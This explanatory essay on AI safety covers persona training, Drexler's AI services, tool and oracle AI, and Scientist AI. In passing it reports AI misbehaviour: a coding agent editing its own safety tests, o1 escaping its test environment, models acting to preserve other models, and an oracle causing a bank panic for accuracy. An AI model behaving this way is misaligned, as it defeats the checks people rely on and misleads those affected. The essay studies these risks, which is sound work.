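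### Training as the choice of a character

A pretrained model can continue a text in the style of many different people. The *persona selection model* is Anthropic's hypothesis that later training mainly makes the model play one character consistently, such as the helpful assistant Claude. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* lists several observations that this hypothesis would explain. One is emergent misalignment, since people who behave badly in one way often behave badly in others. Another is that training a model on old-fashioned bird names led it to answer other questions in Victorian prose, as if it were playing someone from the 1850s.

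The hypothesis might also explain why Anthropic's model misbehaved less when the researchers told it that cheating was acceptable, since someone who cheats with permission needn't be a bad person. If the hypothesis is right, developers may be able to get good behaviour in many situations from relatively few examples. In the essay's example, Claude controls a robot that is making coffee when a baby gets in its way. A kind character would be unlikely to think of kicking the baby aside, and if it did, it would reject the plan because the baby would get hurt.

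The essay's author accepts this account of present models but doubts that the character would survive enough RL to make a model superintelligent. The training text contains no real example of a kind superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate. It would also face decisions involving ideas nobody has had yet. People who became much more intelligent would extend their values by reflecting on them and learning from new experiences. RL on programming and mathematics is a very different process, and the author sees no reason to expect it to lead to the same values. In the comments, the author compares this to firing a paintball at a wall in the dark and having a friend later shoot an arrow at the same wall. The arrow would probably miss the paint.

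One reader replied that people would have no example of a kind superintelligence to follow either, so the comparison is unfair unless the author specifies how people would become more intelligent. Another expected the motives strengthened throughout training to mostly persist, and didn't expect the model to suddenly realise it was superintelligent and start guessing how to behave. For this reader, the danger was that training had rewarded only a show of virtue, which the model might drop once it was powerful enough not to need people's approval. A third reader pointed out that present models don't seem to draw strong conclusions about the distant future from rewards for short tasks.

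The essay gives a good reason to doubt that a superintelligent character would have exactly the values people would choose after long reflection. It goes further and calls the difference "fatal", on the grounds that what people value is fragile. But premise 3 requires a system that would accept the disempowerment of humanity, and a system could differ from people in many ways and still care enough about them not to accept it.

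Another reader suggested training AIs to be safety researchers of roughly human ability, since the text already contains such characters, and leaving most of the work on superintelligence to them. These AIs might conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence yet. In reply to a similar suggestion, the essay's author predicted that if a future version of Claude refused to work for Anthropic for that reason, the company would retrain it.

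## General ability without a single goal-directed agent

The first two premises of the catastrophe argument describe one system that plans towards outcomes and has a stable goal, but general ability might not come in that form. A hospital can diagnose diseases, operate on patients and train new surgeons, although no one on its staff could do everything the hospital does. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could surpass people in a similar way, as a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. If he is right, people could have most of the benefits of superintelligence without building the kind of system the argument describes.

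### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler calls this collection *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS). A service might translate a document, steer a car or check a proof, and it works within limits on time and resources. The collection is comprehensive because it includes services that develop new services. If a laboratory needs a task done that nobody has automated, development services identify the task's purpose, then design, train and test a system to do it. The finished system doesn't contain the development services that built it.

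AI research also consists of tasks, so services could gradually automate it and make the technology improve faster and faster without any system having to rewrite itself.

A service can also know a great deal without having a broad goal. A superhuman translator might draw on psychology, history and chemistry to get a sentence right, but its task would end when the translation was finished. Drexler points out that if intelligence and goals can be combined freely, as Bostrom argues, a highly intelligent system can have a small, short-term goal.

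Drexler expected developers to remove abilities that a service didn't need, because unused abilities take computing power. He compared a specialized service to a racing car, which can't carry a busload of passengers. That prediction has held up poorly. Developers now train one network on almost everything and sell it as a translator, a programmer and a research assistant. Each service's limits come mostly from its instructions and its access to other software, and the network keeps its other abilities.

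Other developments fit his model better. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 project that looks for new uses for existing drugs by running tournaments between hypotheses from several AI agents. They also list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

### One project, stage by stage

Drexler describes stages in which services could carry out an engineering project. The table applies these stages to a laboratory that wants backup cooling for its freezers.

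| Stage | What the services do | Where planning takes place | Who or what chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask the staff what they need; a model of human disapproval points out that nobody has mentioned gas leaks | Hardly any | Staff choose the purpose |
| Specification | Turn the request into limits on temperature and cost, with an automatic shut-off for leaks | Hardly any | Staff approve the limits |
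| Design | Generate, simulate and score thousands of designs | Most of the planning | A scoring rule picks a shortlist |
| Review | Competing services look for faults and explain the risks | A search for ways each design could fail | Staff pick a design or reject them all |
| Use | A fixed controller runs the cooling and sends records to the developers | Simple control only | The controller follows its settings; developers decide on upgrades |

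The design stage contains a strong planner, which will exploit any flaw in the specification. If the specification omits gas, the winning design may keep the compressors running through a leak. Drexler relies on the model of disapproval and the competing reviewers to catch such mistakes. He concedes that systems that give people what they think they want can still have bad results. But the design service's task ends when it delivers the shortlist. Nothing that happens later affects its score, so it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown or by hiding a fault until after installation.

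Drexler thinks the same approach would work for much larger projects. Soares worried that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many jobs, such as running experiments, allocating money and treating patients, and that the law already requires people to approve several of them. He finds it hard to imagine developers training one system to do all of it as a single task. Such training is easier to imagine now that one model can attempt most of the jobs, although the legal requirements would still apply.

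He also expects people to keep control of the most important decisions. A missile defence system has to react faster than a person can, but a government choosing a long-term strategy has time to think. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for people to choose from.

### Whether services could add up to an agent

A collection of services could still behave like one agent. Suppose the laboratory tells its services to keep the freezers cold indefinitely. To save time, the staff let the design service order its own parts, and later let the review service approve the designs. One service now stores the target, another predicts what will happen, a third makes plans and a fourth carries them out. Together they have the parts of a goal-directed planner, though no single service has a long-term goal.

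Drexler denies that a collection of AI services has to act as a single agent. People can ask one service to criticise another's proposal, which they couldn't do if the collection were a single agent. He adds that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one. However, he accepts that services could be combined into a fully general agent, and says more study is needed on how to avoid agent-like behaviour emerging by accident.

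He is more confident that developers can prevent services from colluding, partly because he thinks a fixed program cannot negotiate or adapt to another system's purposes. This is true of a simple image classifier, but a language model with frozen parameters can still read another model's message and respond to it. The University of California study described earlier, in which AI models acted to preserve other models, is another reason to doubt his confidence.

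### Tools and oracles

An older proposal is to build AI that only provides information. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern quotes a definition by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under this definition, a *tool* and an agent both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it with an explanation. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. It has no reason to trick a driver who prefers a different one.

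A tool of this kind still performs the search that worried Yudkowsky, and its explanation may leave out a drawback that matters to people. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best use of its owner's resources should count itself as one of those resources. The most efficient plan may then be to put the tool in charge. The owner could refuse, but might not want to if the plan looked good enough.

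Whether an AI adviser manipulates its user depends partly on how developers score its advice. Suppose a plan would score 10 if the user carried it out. An honest description has a 50 per cent chance of persuading the user, while one that hides the drawbacks has a 90 per cent chance. If the score depends on what the user does, the honest description scores 5 on average and the misleading one scores 9. Drexler proposes scoring advice as if the user will follow it. Both descriptions then score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding the drawbacks, but developers would still have to train it to describe plans accurately. Drexler also warns that companies competing for users may favour appealing advice over good advice.

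Predictions raise a similar problem. An *oracle* is a system that only answers questions, but people act on the answers. Suppose an oracle announces a 10 per cent chance that a bank will fail this month. Customers stay calm, and the chance really is 10 per cent. If it announces 99 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99 per cent. Either forecast is correct once announced, but if developers reward the oracle for accuracy, it does better by causing the panic, because its average squared error is then about 0.01 instead of 0.09.

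*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests reporting a set of values in such cases instead of picking one. The paper also notes that people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answers, so no design can remove that influence and stay useful. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned oracle provides little safety, which makes how developers train an oracle more important than how they isolate it.

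### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a question-answering system that training gives no stake in the results of its answers. They call it *Scientist AI*. One of them is Michael Cohen, who made the argument about the box and the camera. The system has a world model that proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If D is the data, x the question and its context, y a possible answer and t a theory, the inference system aims to calculate

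P(y | x, D) = Σ P(t | D) × P(y | x, t), summed over all theories t.

Suppose the laboratory assistant wants to mute a gas alarm and the Scientist AI has to check the plan. It assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a faulty sensor and 10 per cent to a real leak. Muting the alarm has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm if the sensor is faulty, and a 30 per cent chance if the leak is real. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. If the laboratory accepts no more than 1 per cent, the system blocks the plan. A system that relied only on the most likely explanation would have put the risk at 0.1 per cent and allowed it.

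Besides checking an agent's actions like this, Bengio and colleagues foresee two more uses: helping human scientists and helping researchers build smarter AI more safely. They think probabilistic predictions could also be used to design experiments, so that science would not need agents trained by RL.

Several features of the design are meant to keep the system from having goals. Developers train it to explain a fixed set of data, and they never reward it for what happens after it answers. It can also make its predictions for an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. In the bank example, it would estimate the chance that the bank would fail if the system said nothing. This removes the incentive to cause a panic, but the estimate could become wrong once customers heard it. A second copy of the system could therefore check whether releasing an answer would do harm, and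 withhold it if so.

Bengio and colleagues also want the system to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company has said its product is safe, the training data should record that the company said so and leave open whether it is true. Likewise, a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off would be evidence about what people write, and the system would have to explain the robot's wish without acquiring it.

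Work since then has been mainly theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that training of this kind is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause a disaster despite its safety checks, the system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few of the possible starting systems for training would do this, and that training does not directly reward it.

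This is a counting argument, like the ones for scheming, but with the opposite conclusion. It depends on how independent the errors are. If a disaster requires 50 particular mistakes, each with an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all 50 is 10⁻⁵⁰. If one flaw in reasoning causes all 50, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Bengio and colleagues state assumptions about training that are meant to rule out such a common cause, and experiments would have to show whether real networks satisfy them.

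The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and people could still use the system as part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues specify what separating claims from facts must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most designs with built-in safety differ considerably from the standard way of training leading models. The long-term plan for Scientist AI is to train both parts from scratch, which would be expensive for companies that have already invested in another approach.

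### Why an agent might do better

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, the first of which is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare opening moves.

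Falling prices strengthen this argument. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. Suppose a project now needs $90 of computing and $10 of human review. After two years the computing would cost less than $6, and review would account for nearly two-thirds of the total. Customers would then save much more by removing the reviewer than by buying a cheaper model. Gwern adds that people who ask Google Maps for directions would rather arrive without having to drive.

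This is a strong reason to expect autonomy in routine work, where mistakes do little harm. It is weaker where one mistake could be ruinous, because customers may pay for review to prevent it. Drexler's distinction between quick reactions and long-term strategy still applies.

Gwern's second reason is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a sample spoils, out of 1,000 possible settings. It will usually need hundreds of tests if they are chosen at random, but only ten if it can choose each test after seeing the last result, because it can then halve the range every time. A network can likewise learn which parts of an input to attend to, how long to compute and which examples to train on. Gwern also offers a simple proof that, with enough experience, an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can do everything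 a tool can and can stop acting when acting doesn't help.

The proof assumes that the agent's score measures what people want. An agent with more actions available also has more ways to exploit a bad score, as the coding agent did when it edited its own safety tests. Many of the choices in Gwern's examples also occur within a computation or a single experiment. A system that picks the next temperature to test doesn't need a goal that outlasts the experiment. Gwern replies that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings, and that a system can do more the further its control extends. That is plausible, but it makes agency a matter of degree. A system could gain much of the benefit of agency by choosing its own data and computation, without controlling a factory.

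### Unavoidable, or merely useful

Capable AI might have to be an agent, or people might build agents because they find them useful. Tarsney considers the first claim "not at all obvious" and the second likely. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends both. It claims that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, citing OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. But o1 was trained by RL to solve difficult problems, so the example doesn't show that a system trained only to predict would behave the same way. The supplement's other claim, that companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them, is much easier to accept.

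The catastrophe argument depends only on the second claim, because one sufficiently dangerous agent would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of 20 developers independently has a 5 per cent chance of building such an agent, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. Safe alternatives help only if they make people less likely to build dangerous agents or better able to stop them.

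However, an agent can be useful to customers without having the kind of goal the argument requires. Someone who wants a program finished by Friday has no reason to pay for an agent that still cares about the program next year, although a customer who wants to make as much money as possible, indefinitely, might well pay for one whose goal has no end date.

What governments can do also depends on which of the two claims is true. If developers build agents only because they are useful, a law like the one Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Science* could make the dangerous kinds unprofitable. But if every sufficiently capable system becomes an agent, a developer trying to build a tool would get an agent anyway, and governments would have to limit capability itself.

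Drexler accepts that someone will probably build a general, self-improving agent unless others prevent it. He expects this to happen in a world that already has superintelligent services for advice and security, which would make premise 5 less likely. His argument depends on the services arriving first. Companies now build services and agents from the same models, so people may have little time to prepare defences.
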